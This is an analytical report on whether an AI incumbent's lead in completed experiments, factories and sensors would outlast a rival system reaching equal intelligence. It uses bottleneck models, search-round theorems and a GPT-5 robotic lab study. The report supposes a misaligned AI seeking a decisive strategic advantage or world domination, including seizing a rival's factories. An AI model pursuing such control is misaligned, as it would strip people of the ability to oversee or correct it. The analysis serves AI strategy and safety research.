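# Whether a head start in experiments, factories and sensors outlasts equal intelligence

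## The head start and what it would mean for it to last

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, a head start is the time during which one AI system can do things that no rival system can yet do. In that time the system gains software, but also completed experiments, factory-built machines and instruments placed around the world. Writers on AI strategy disagree about whether these physical gains would still matter much once a rival became equally intelligent. The disagreement matters most for a misaligned system, whose aims differ from those its developers intended, because one way to restrain such a system would be to set an equally capable one against it. No contest of this kind has taken place, so the evidence has to come from industry, weapons programmes, laboratory science and explicit models.

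Suppose an AI system has spent two years running laboratories that test battery materials and drug candidates, building factories that make robots and more factory equipment, and placing sensors across farms, oceans and cities. Then a second system reaches comparable intelligence, meaning that it reasons, designs and plans about as well as the first when given the same information and computing power. This report calls the first system, together with whoever it serves, the incumbent, and the second system the latecomer. The latecomer starts with far fewer laboratories, factories and sensors.

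### What the incumbent has accumulated

The two years have left the incumbent with three things. Its experimental records contain the results of its trials, including the failures, and the settings that produced them. Its productive plant consists of factories, robots, power supplies and the tools that make more of each. Its sensor networks are the instruments already in place and still sending new readings. Their past readings count as part of the records.

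A rival can obtain intelligence sooner than experiments, factories or sensors. A trained model's parameters are stored in a file, so a thief with the file and enough computers can run the model. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper that disputes the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence, says that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined and well-resourced state. The paper also mentions distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the leading one. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce merely by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power.

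The recent record is consistent with this. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, for roughly a year after March 2023. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, reports that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The gap between countries is longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as fourteen.

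The United States kept a large lead in AI hardware while its lead in models nearly disappeared. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure.

These figures probably make the follower look somewhat closer to the leader than it is. They cover only released models, and many of the underlying tests have a maximum score, so two strong systems will score close together near the top even if they differ a lot. They also come from years in which people still directed AI research. *Against racing to AGI* allows that better AI might find more efficient training methods, which would yield still better AI, and that a large lead could then open quickly. The case above sets this possibility aside by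 assuming that the latecomer catches up in intelligence, but the latecomer still has to put up its own buildings. Experimental records fall somewhere between intelligence and buildings, because someone had to run the experiments, but the written results can be copied like any other file.

### Stocks, flows and imitation

Management scholars worked on a version of this problem decades before it came up for AI. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) asked why some firms keep an advantage that their rivals can see and want to copy. They distinguished a stock, which is what a firm has accumulated by a given moment, from a flow, which is what it adds or loses per unit of time. In their bathtub analogy, the water level is the firm's know-how, the tap is its research spending, and a leak is the rate at which old know-how becomes obsolete.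 A firm can increase its research spending immediately, but its know-how takes time to build up.

The difference can be very large for factories and equipment. Forethought estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on such capital would add about 0.25% of that total annually, unless its factories and equipment could also build more factories and equipment.

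Anything a rival can simply buy gives no lasting advantage, on this view. What matters is the stock that no market sells, such as the loyalty of dealers or a reputation for quality, because a rival must build it for itself. Dierickx and Cool named five properties that govern how hard the building is:

- *Time compression diseconomies* are the extra cost of accumulating the same stock in less time: an MBA student may not learn in one year what two years would have taught, even with twice as much of every other input.
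- *Asset mass efficiencies* make a large stock easier to add to than a small one, as when a firm with a great deal of research know-how is better placed to make the next breakthrough.
- *Interconnectedness* ties the growth of one stock to the level of another: a manufacturer with no service network hears fewer suggestions from customers, and its technology advances more slowly.
- *Asset erosion* is decay in the absence of upkeep, which is what happens to a brand when its owner stops advertising and consumers forget it.
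- *Causal ambiguity* means that nobody, perhaps not even the owner, can fully say what produced the stock; in drug research, for instance, many firms pay for uncertain projects and only a few hit the jackpot.

The property that matters most for a head start is the penalty for haste, and it has a simple form. Write *K*(*r*, *T*) for the know-how that a firm gains by spending at rate *r* for a time *T*. Time compression diseconomies then mean that

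*K*(*r*, *T*) > *K*(2*r*, *T*/2).

A slower programme yields more than a faster one with the same total spending. Dierickx and Cool explain this as ordinary diminishing returns, with time as the fixed input, and cite studies from the 1960s in which crash research programmes did worse than slower ones. Those programmes relied on human researchers, who tire and need training. How much of the penalty for rushing would remain for an AI system depends on how much of it came from the people rather than the experiments.

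Erosion is the only property on the list that works against the incumbent, because a lead in a stock that decays quickly soon disappears. An owner large enough to maintain its stock cheaply can still stay ahead. But Dierickx and Cool think an unequal position is extremely hard to sustain when the stock decays quickly and building it in a hurry also costs more, presumably because the leader has to keep rebuilding in a hurry too.

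They add two qualifications that are easy to overlook when applying the framework to a new subject. Many assets have none of the five properties, and a rival may not need to imitate an asset if it can find a substitute. Xerox once dominated the market for smaller copiers with the help of a large service network. Canon didn't build such a network. It designed copiers that needed much less servicing, which made part of Xerox's network unnecessary. A latecomer would be in Canon's position if it found a product or a weapon for which the incumbent's records and factories were of no use.

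Jay Barney, whose earlier work Dierickx and Cool were criticising, published a comment in the same issue, *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Barney, 1989). He argued that the cost of accumulating a stock over many years has to be set against the value of the strategies it makes possible. He had earlier claimed that firms which all know what a resource is worth will bid its price up to about its value, so that only luck or better information leaves a profit. For the AI case, this means counting what the incumbent gave up, since the computing power, energy and money it put into factories for two years did not go into better models or defences. If building 100 extra factories meant giving up other advantages worth 90 factories, the incumbent's net lead at the moment of parity is small. The comparison with firms is imperfect, because a firm that pays more for an asset than the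 asset returns has made a mistake, whereas a system that wanted control might willingly give up more than any profit could justify.

### Four meanings of a lasting lead

"The lead lasts" can mean at least four things.

1. A time lag remains: the latecomer still needs some period to reach the stock that the incumbent holds now.
2. An absolute gap remains: the incumbent still has more factories, records or sensors, by some number.
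3. A ratio gap remains: the incumbent's stock divided by the latecomer's, at the same moment, is still well above one.
4. The incumbent can still determine the outcome of whatever the two are contesting.

Published figures already use more than one of these measures. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. It also gave the lead as 8 points on its index. The two figures don't have to rise or fall together, and a small example shows how much the four meanings can differ.

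Suppose the incumbent has 120 factories and the latecomer has 20 when the latecomer matches the incumbent's intelligence. Each then builds 50 a year. After four years, both acquire better machinery and build 100 a year.

| Years after parity | Incumbent | Latecomer | Time lag | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 20 | 2 years | 100 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 220 | 120 | 2 years | 100 | 1.8 |
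| 4 | 320 | 220 | 1 year | 100 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 720 | 620 | 1 year | 100 | 1.2 |

The absolute gap never changes. The time lag halves, because building 100 factories now takes one year instead of two. The ratio gap falls from six to barely more than one. After eight years, the incumbent has kept its whole lead in the number of factories, but its lead as a ratio has almost vanished.

Whether the incumbent can still determine the outcome depends on the contest, so the table doesn't show it. If the incumbent needs three times as many factories as the latecomer to overpower it, it can do so for about seven months and never again. If it needs a surplus of 100 factories, whatever the totals, it can do so throughout. Under other patterns of growth, the ratio and the absolute gap change differently. Forethought notes that if two economies grow at the same exponential rate, one that starts eight times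 larger stays eight times larger. The absolute gap between them then widens every year.

The effects of a lead can outlast the lead itself. If an incumbent used its seven months to seize the latecomer's factories, the later rows of the table would no longer apply. Forethought describes a peaceful version, in which a country far ahead in technology reaches the limits of what technology can do and stops growing, so the others would eventually catch up. If the leader has claimed most of the solar system's energy and materials by then, it will still have a permanent lead in resources.

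### When a lead is decisive

The extreme case is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2014 he defined it as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This definition is demanding enough to exclude an AI system that destroyed humanity but perished in the attempt. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the superiority required can change over time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

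Some of the literature on AI strategy expects a leader to reach that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, beyond a certain point, the leading actor can hold its advantage indefinitely or even widen it. One route it lists is an explosion in production capacity once AI has automated key industries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the underlying idea the durable lead assumption and doubts it. One mechanism it examines is that early leaders secure infrastructure that competitors struggle to replicate. It considers the move from a temporary speed advantage to a permanent position the weak step.

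*Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that no single step in capability is decisive, so a lead would have to be large. A system at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. The paper also cites work by Ding and Dafoe, according to which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If that is right, equal intelligence would not by itself make the two sides equally strong, and the factories one side had already built would matter a great deal.

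The argument that the incumbent's head start outlasts equal intelligence can now be set out in four premises:

1. Some knowledge and some plant take calendar time to acquire, and neither intelligence nor resources can remove that time.
2. The latecomer must spend that time itself, because it can neither infer the result by reasoning nor copy it from the incumbent.
3. The incumbent's stock keeps its value and goes on growing in the meantime.
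4. The gap that remains is large enough to decide the contest.

All four premises have to be true, and the first three have to be true of the same stock. A drug trial that takes three years supports the first premise, but it doesn't help the incumbent if the latecomer can steal the results in an afternoon. A factory that nobody can steal doesn't help either if the latecomer can build its equal in a month. Even if the first three premises are true, they establish only that some gap remains in time, in number or in ratio. The fourth premise is needed to get from that gap to control of the outcome, and it requires a claim about how such contests are won.

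## Why more laboratories cannot always shorten an experiment

Suppose the latecomer has enough money to rent or build as many laboratories as it likes. If enough of them could complete two years of experiments in a week, the first premise would fail, because money would have removed the delay. Whether they could depends on how much each experiment needs the results of earlier ones.

In a programme searching for a better battery electrolyte, each test cell might have to charge and discharge for ten days before it gives a usable result. That wait is the experiment's *latency*. The programme's *width* is the number of cells on test at the same time. Its *serial depth* is the number of batches that must run one after another because the results of each batch determine what to test in the next. Extra laboratories add width but don't change the latency, and they reduce the serial depth only if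 someone finds a way to run in one batch what used to take several.

### Amdahl's law and a worked programme

Computer architects met the same limit when they tried to speed up programs by adding processors. Let *s* be the share of the original running time that has to stay sequential, and let *N* processors, or laboratories, divide the rest equally. Amdahl's law then gives

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

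If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten laboratories finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 finish 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 finish 9.9 times as fast. The speedup stays below 10 however many laboratories there are. If half the work is sequential, the speedup stays below 2, and ten laboratories already reach 1.8.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the law to AI in science, with faster thinking in place of extra processors. In his example, AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, so the whole job goes only about 65% faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise that to 67%. He concedes the calculation is simplistic, since it assumes that the proportions of the bottlenecks stay the same.

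Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size. In *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, Sun and Ni (1992) studied it alongside a fixed-time version, in which extra processors do a bigger job in the same time. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 laboratories cannot finish the original programme ten times faster, but they can do about 90 times as much work in the original time. A latecomer with many laboratories could therefore overtake the incumbent in the number of materials tested and still be waiting for one long chain of tests to finish.

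How tightly the slow part binds depends on whether a programme can manage with less of it. In a model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where *L* is the amount of human labour and σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. Let AI do 90% of the tasks. If extra work on one task cannot make up for another at all, so that σ is close to 0, the ceiling is ten times what the people could achieve alone, which is Amdahl's limit again. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is a hundred times. Physical experiments could play the part of human labour in the same formula, and the ceiling would then depend on how far a system could get by with fewer, better-chosen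 tests. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), likewise treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of three quantities that determine how much AI speeds up a field, next to the share of tasks it performs and its productivity at them.

Suppose a programme has 12 rounds, each of which needs the results of the one before. Each round takes ten days for a physical run and three for analysis, so the programme takes 156 days. An AI system that analyses the results instantly cuts this to 120 days, a speed-up of 1.3 times. More laboratories won't shorten the programme further if each round already has all the samples it can use. But if the latecomer can use them to merge the 12 rounds into four, the programme takes only 40 days.

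Merging rounds can require many more tests, depending on how the questions interact. Suppose the first round compares ten electrodes, the second compares ten coatings for the winning electrode, and the third compares ten electrolytes for that pair. Done in order, the three rounds take 30 tests. To merge them, the latecomer has to prepare for every possible winner, which means testing about 1,000 combinations at once. Merging 12 such rounds into four raises the total from 120 tests to about 4,000, which a rich latecomer might well afford. Merging all 12 into one would take about a trillion. If the best coating is the same for every electrode, and the other choices are just as independent, 120 tests in a single round are enough.

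*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could produce artificial general intelligence, argues that investment is less effective at speeding up large projects when known sub-problems must be solved one after another. Slow feedback, such as lengthy real-time training in the physical world, limits the speed of the entire project.

### The cost of trying everything at once

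Running more laboratories in parallel helps most when a programme has many independent candidates and needs only one to work. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) analysed projects of this kind, with many possible technical approaches, each with a low chance of success, and showed that better scheduling can reduce the expected time to completion.

In a simple version of this trade, each approach takes a year to test and has a 10% chance of success, and there is no shortage of approaches. The laboratory starts testing a fixed number each year and stops after the first year in which at least one succeeds.

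| Approaches tested at once | Expected years | Expected number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 23 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 50 |

Testing ten approaches at once instead of one saves more than eight years and requires about five extra tests. Going from 20 to 50 saves less than two months and requires about 27 extra tests. The expected time never falls below one year, because a single test takes that long.

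The extra tests are an instance of what Dierickx and Cool call time compression diseconomies, the added costs of doing something faster. The crash programmes in the studies they cited relied on human researchers, but tiredness and lack of training play no part in this example. The faster programme costs more because it runs tests that a slower one would have skipped after its first success.

Hurrying may still be worthwhile. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. He also found higher profits from combining parallel and successive trials. By this reasoning, a latecomer that believed its survival depended on catching up would test many approaches at once and accept the waste.

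### Research tools as a limit

These examples assume the work is already divided into tests, but in a real programme somebody has to work out how to divide it. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that economists have left this task out of their growth models. He reasons that a company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output of goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce almost nothing more than one team would, because two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one.

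More researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing so "parallelization technology". His examples include Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, and a simulator accurate enough to let engineers test many changes to a production line in parallel. The effective amount of research is then whichever is smaller, the raw research inputs or the amount that the available parallelization technology can use:

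effective research = min(raw inputs, usable inputs).

He illustrates this with a team trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds.

In his model, what happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as quickly as research inputs grow, progress accelerates explosively, as conventionally forecast. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology as a whole, the explosive acceleration happens later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

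Trammell identifies two separate obstacles in AI research itself. The first is that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more runs but doesn't shorten any of them, as faster chips would. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating one another's work and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects AI systems to be much better at this than people are, because new copies can start with the same parameters and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Automating research could therefore greatly increase the number of researchers a project can use. He thinks this jump would happen only once, after which coordination would again limit the number of researchers, though at a higher level.

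He doesn't know which of his three cases describes the world. He thinks that in the past, a lack of researchers usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them, and he writes that the value of the relevant parameter "has barely been studied". He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it, to see how large a group can get before additional agents mostly duplicate work.

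In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy that fully automates software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. This held even with bottlenecks, as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about software from evidence on past returns to research, which Trammell would call informative but incomplete. Writers who expect very fast progress accept that it would be uneven. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts a century of technological development in less than ten years, with mathematics and computational biology speeding up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

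In a contest between an incumbent and a latecomer, who has the better research tools matters more than how fast the whole economy accelerates. Trammell's ceiling applies to today's tools, and he allows that better ones, including better robots, might make it possible to rebuild the factory much more quickly. A latecomer that can buy or copy tools the incumbent had to invent would go through the same steps faster. But if the incumbent keeps its simulators and coordination software to itself, it could progress faster than an equally intelligent latecomer with the same number of laboratories.

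### How many rounds a search needs

Computer scientists have worked out how many rounds of questions certain search problems need, and the number varies enormously between problems. In each round, a searcher can ask any number of questions but must choose them all before seeing any of that round's answers.

Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, studied how to find the best of many options when each test gives a noisy answer. In their model, a searcher has *n* coins with unknown chances of landing heads and must pick the *k* coins with the highest chances. A coin could stand for a drug candidate that works in an unknown fraction of trials. They proved that log\* *n* rounds of tosses are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor, to find the best coins with the smallest worst-case number of tosses. The function log\* counts how many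 times one must take the logarithm of *n* before the result is one or less, and it grows so slowly that five rounds are enough for any realistic number of options. The best earlier methods needed a number of rounds proportional to log *n*.

One way to find the best of many coins is to toss them all, discard the worse ones and repeat with the rest. A standard version discards half the coins in each round, so it takes 16 rounds to get from 65,536 coins to one. A newer version takes five rounds because it discards a larger fraction in each round, which leaves more tosses for each remaining coin. If a toss takes ten days and all the tosses in a round run at the same time, the standard version takes 160 days and the newer one takes 50.

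A searcher with enough laboratories can finish in even fewer rounds. With *r* rounds, the number of tosses grows with *n* times a repeated logarithm, meaning the logarithm applied *r* times to *n*, plus a term for the required confidence. For 65,536 coins, the repeated logarithm is 16 with one round, 4 with two, 2 with three and 1 with four. So a latecomer able to run up to about 16 times as many tosses, constants aside, could finish in a single round of ten days. For a problem like this, a head start of many successive rounds gives almost no protection against a rival with enough laboratories.

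Few rounds also suffice for a broader class of problems in which each new observation adds less the more one already has. According to *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, this class includes some kinds of sequential experimental design. Even if the number of rounds grows only as the product of two logarithms, the searcher can come almost as close to the best possible policy as any efficient method is likely to.

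In other problems, asking a huge number of questions at once achieves very little. The best-studied one is non-smooth convex optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface that may have creases. The surface has no false valleys, but it can have a great many dimensions, one for each setting the searcher can adjust. The searcher asks a question by picking a point and learning the height and slope there.

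Nemirovski (1994), in *On Parallel Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*, considered such surfaces over a cube with *n* dimensions. A searcher who asks one question at a time needs about *n* ln(1/ε) questions to come within ε of the lowest height. Nemirovski proved that a searcher who asks *K* questions per round still needs, in the worst case, at least a constant times

(*n* / ln(2*Kn*))^(1/3) × ln(1/ε)

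rounds. The number of simultaneous questions appears only inside a logarithm. With a million dimensions, going from a thousand questions per round to a billion lowers this minimum by about 15%. It is only a minimum, though, and it is far below the number of rounds needed with one question at a time, so the result doesn't rule out a large gain from the first few thousand parallel questions.

*Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives a sharper result for surfaces over a ball with *d* dimensions. It compares gradient descent, which measures the slope at one point, steps downhill and repeats, with searches that can ask a very large number of questions per round (any fixed power of *d*). For roughly the first √*d* rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the extra questions bring no significant improvement in the worst case. With a million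 dimensions, asking a million questions per round is essentially no better than asking one for about the first 1,000 rounds.

The proof uses a surface built from a list of secret directions, each at right angles to the others. The searcher needs these directions to find the lowest point. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any guess is nearly at right angles to a direction that the searcher doesn't know yet. Small offsets in the surface then ensure that each round of guesses reveals only the next direction on the list, however many guesses it contains. Nemirovski's early version of this construction works for about *d*^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck and colleagues reached √*d* by adding a second surface that hides the information everywhere except near the centre.

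After that point, making more queries in each round does reduce the number of rounds. For an accuracy of 0.01 with a million dimensions, gradient descent needs about 10,000 rounds, while Bubeck and colleagues' parallel method needs about 2,200, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. But the parallel method requires about 20 trillion queries in total, compared with 10,000 for gradient descent.

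These are worst-case theorems about surfaces built to be difficult, and there is no reason to expect natural problems to be like that. They also assume that the searcher learns about the surface only by querying it, whereas a chemist already knows some chemistry. But the reason for the difference between the two problems still applies to real research. The searcher can test all the coins at once because they are all available from the start, but on the creased surface, the searcher needs the last answer to know what to ask next. Screening a fixed list of compounds resembles the coins. Finding out why a promising compound fails, and then designing its successor, is closer to the creased surface.

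### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

A recent experiment illustrates depth, width and latency when an AI system designs the tests. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how OpenAI's model GPT-5 directed a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the machinery of cells in a mixture outside any living cell. The mixture has many interacting ingredients, so people find it hard to optimise by intuition.

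GPT-5 designed plates of reactions, robots ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures. The six rounds used 146, 32, 64, 48, 62 and 128 plates. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 distinct mixtures in these rounds, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in the whole project. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the larger totals for the six rounds. The work took six months, including two for the last three rounds.

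The best mixture made the fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best published cost of $698, and yielded 27% more per litre. Smith and colleagues took the $698 figure from Olsen and colleagues, who published their mixture in August 2025, so the comparison is between two laboratories' results. The $422 result also came from tests in small tubes, which staff ran by hand. The same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein in the robots' standard plates, probably because less oxygen reached it.

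Smith and colleagues write in their abstract that human work was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but the body of the paper shows that people did more. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that controlled the robots. After the first round showed large differences between copies of the same mixture, staff changed the stock solutions and tested the new ones by hand. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA template and the cell extract before the fourth round. Performance rose most in that round, when GPT-5 also gained internet access, data analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the model. OpenAI adds that the result covers one protein and one version of the process.

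The timing matters more for the first premise than the cost does. A reaction normally incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Six successive 30-hour incubations take seven and a half days, less than 5% of the six months. Much of the remaining time presumably went into running hundreds of plates through a limited set of machines, obtaining new ingredients and changing the process. More laboratories or better planning could have shortened some of that. Preparing the cell extract also involves waiting, since the bacteria must grow before anyone can break them open. A latecomer would therefore need more than seven and a half days to repeat the programme, but almost certainly less than six months.

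A latecomer might also skip some rounds. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 needed three rounds to set the new record once it had the tools and the paper. Those rounds built on data and repairs from the earlier ones, so three may be too few for someone starting fresh. For instance, the faulty stock solutions were found only by running the plates, but a latecomer who began with better solutions would not need to find that fault.

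### The shortest chain of necessary steps

The latecomer has to wait only for the shortest chain of steps that leads to the incumbent's result with the tools it has, rather than repeat the incumbent's whole history. Each programme that reaches the result takes as long as the total latency of its longest sequence of dependent steps, and the shortest chain is the smallest of these totals. The incumbent's own programme is one of the options, so if the latecomer's tools are at least as good, the shortest chain cannot be longer than the incumbent's history. It is usually shorter, because the incumbent didn't know in advance which steps it would need.

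Suppose the incumbent spent nine rounds on each of two battery chemistries that failed, then succeeded with a third after 12 rounds. At 13 days a round, this took 390 days. A latecomer that doesn't know which chemistry works can investigate all three at once. It needs up to three times the laboratory space, but the failed chemistries don't delay it, so it has the answer after 12 rounds, or 156 days. With instant analysis and the merging described earlier, it needs 40 days.

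This works only if the failures did not contribute to the success. If the second chemistry failed because of an impurity, and the third worked only because the incumbent had learned to remove it, some of those failed rounds belong to the chain. The latecomer must then repeat them or learn about the impurity in another way. It also won't know the shortest chain in advance. Some of its own attempts will fail, and if it tests too few approaches at a time, it may take longer than the incumbent did.

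The first premise can therefore be true while protecting much less than the whole head start. A two-year lead in experiments may take a latecomer two years to close, or only a few weeks, depending on how many of those experiments had to be done one after another. The incumbent's best-protected knowledge comes from single experiments that take a long time, such as creep tests, in which a metal part stays under load for years to show how it slowly deforms. Even a latecomer with a thousand laboratories must wait three years for the result of a three-year test, unless it can work out the answer without running the test.

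## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

People routinely work out the results of tests without running them. An engineer can use the known strength of steel to calculate how much a bridge will carry, so she doesn't have to load it until it collapses. The second premise of the incumbent's case is that the latecomer cannot work out the incumbent's results in the same way. Its strength depends on how many of those results the latecomer can calculate and how many it has to measure.

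### Six ways to need fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. They then give six ways in which more thought can shorten the wait:

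1. *Reinterpret old data.* Earlier observations may already contain the answer, which makes the test unnecessary.
2. *Find a faster test* that is about as reliable as the slow one.
3. *Run many quick, unreliable tests* at the same time and combine the results.
4. *Put several tests into one*, and accept that the data will be harder to interpret.
5. *Build faster apparatus.* Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, a researcher might order one bacterium with the genes to make them all.
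6. *Design for every likely answer.* A device that works under all of the ten best guesses needs no test to choose between them.

Statisticians already use the third and fourth methods and know when they fail. Suppose a quick test of an alloy gives the right result 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, so a laboratory could replace one slow test with 25 quick ones run side by side. But if the quick test is always wrong about a certain kind of alloy, all 25 results will be wrong.

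Combining tests depends on a similar assumption. A chemist who wants to know the effects of seven ingredients could try all 128 possible combinations. If each ingredient has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture, eight well-chosen combinations are enough. If the ingredients interact, the chemist can attribute an effect to the wrong ingredient and see no sign of the error in the eight results.

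Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly because a failed trial costs almost nothing. Builders of space probes get only one launch, so they put far more effort into the design and include general-purpose instruments that they can direct later from the ground. People therefore substitute thought for trials when trials become expensive. Probe builders can do this partly because other engineers have already measured how the materials and components behave.

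### General relativity and the human genome

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of reasoning that got ahead of experiment is Einstein's theory of general relativity. They write that eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data. In May 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that the sun's gravity had bent their light as predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares think the wait didn't hold up any real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not.

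The eight years run from 1911, when Einstein first predicted a measurable bending of starlight near the sun, to the eclipse of 1919. He completed the theory only in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. His 1911 prediction was about half the correct size, and he corrected it by further reasoning, without a new measurement. That correction supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case more than the eight years do.

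Mercury's orbit is a less helpful example for them. The orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory allows. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal points out that astronomers detected this through centuries of precise telescope observations. An earlier version of Einstein's theory, from 1913, gave less than half of the observed excess, and he later listed this among his reasons for abandoning it. He did not need a new experiment because others had already published the observations. If only one of two equally gifted physicists had had the records of Mercury, the other would have lacked the check that helped Einstein reject his earlier version.

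Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilisation could have tested the theory sooner. With spaceflight, comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground would have taken less than a day. They also mention that the builders of GPS satellites designed the clocks to run with or without Einstein's correction, so they were ready for either result. Both examples assume a rocket, and a latecomer that had to build one first would need years to complete the one-day test.

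Yudkowsky and Soares's other large example is the Human Genome Project, whose planners expected to spend 15 years and $3 billion. By their account, it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and mapped most of the genome in its final two years with better methods and equipment. Biologists still had to read the DNA with machines rather than infer the sequence from what they already knew, but the machines became much faster. A latecomer that could buy those machines on its first day might have repeated most of the work in about two years instead of 13. The project is therefore good evidence that a rival can catch up quickly when faster equipment is for sale, but not that reasoning can replace measurement.

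### Observations that fit several theories

In an older short story, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. titotal takes this to mean that the system would deduce the theory, and argues that it could not.

Bayes' rule shows what such a deduction would need. For two theories *A* and *B*,

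new odds of *A* against *B* = old odds × (probability of the observation if *A* is true / probability of the observation if *B* is true).

If two theories make an observation equally probable, the ratio of those probabilities is one, and the observation leaves the odds between the theories unchanged. More intelligence can't change that, but it can help a reasoner estimate the odds better before the observation, or find a prediction on which the theories differ.

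An apple speeding up as it falls fits Newton's idea that masses attract each other, but it also fits a ground that pulls on everything with a constant force, or a camera on an accelerating spaceship. The obvious test is whether two apples attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction is about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for the apples' acceleration is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the laboratory, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal adds that such an experiment never happens by accident. The pictures of the apple and the grass in titotal's essay are also computer-generated, so any law of gravity that a system deduced from them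 would be false.

On a weaker reading, which titotal also allows for, Yudkowsky claimed only that the system would think of the equations. General relativity is short to write down, so a powerful enough reasoner might well include it among its candidate theories, but it would still need telescopes to rank it above the others. titotal also grants that an AI with the same information as human physicists could have found the laws of physics far faster than they did. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, because both sides expect a better reasoner to learn more from each observation. They differ over how often the existing observations are the ones it needs.

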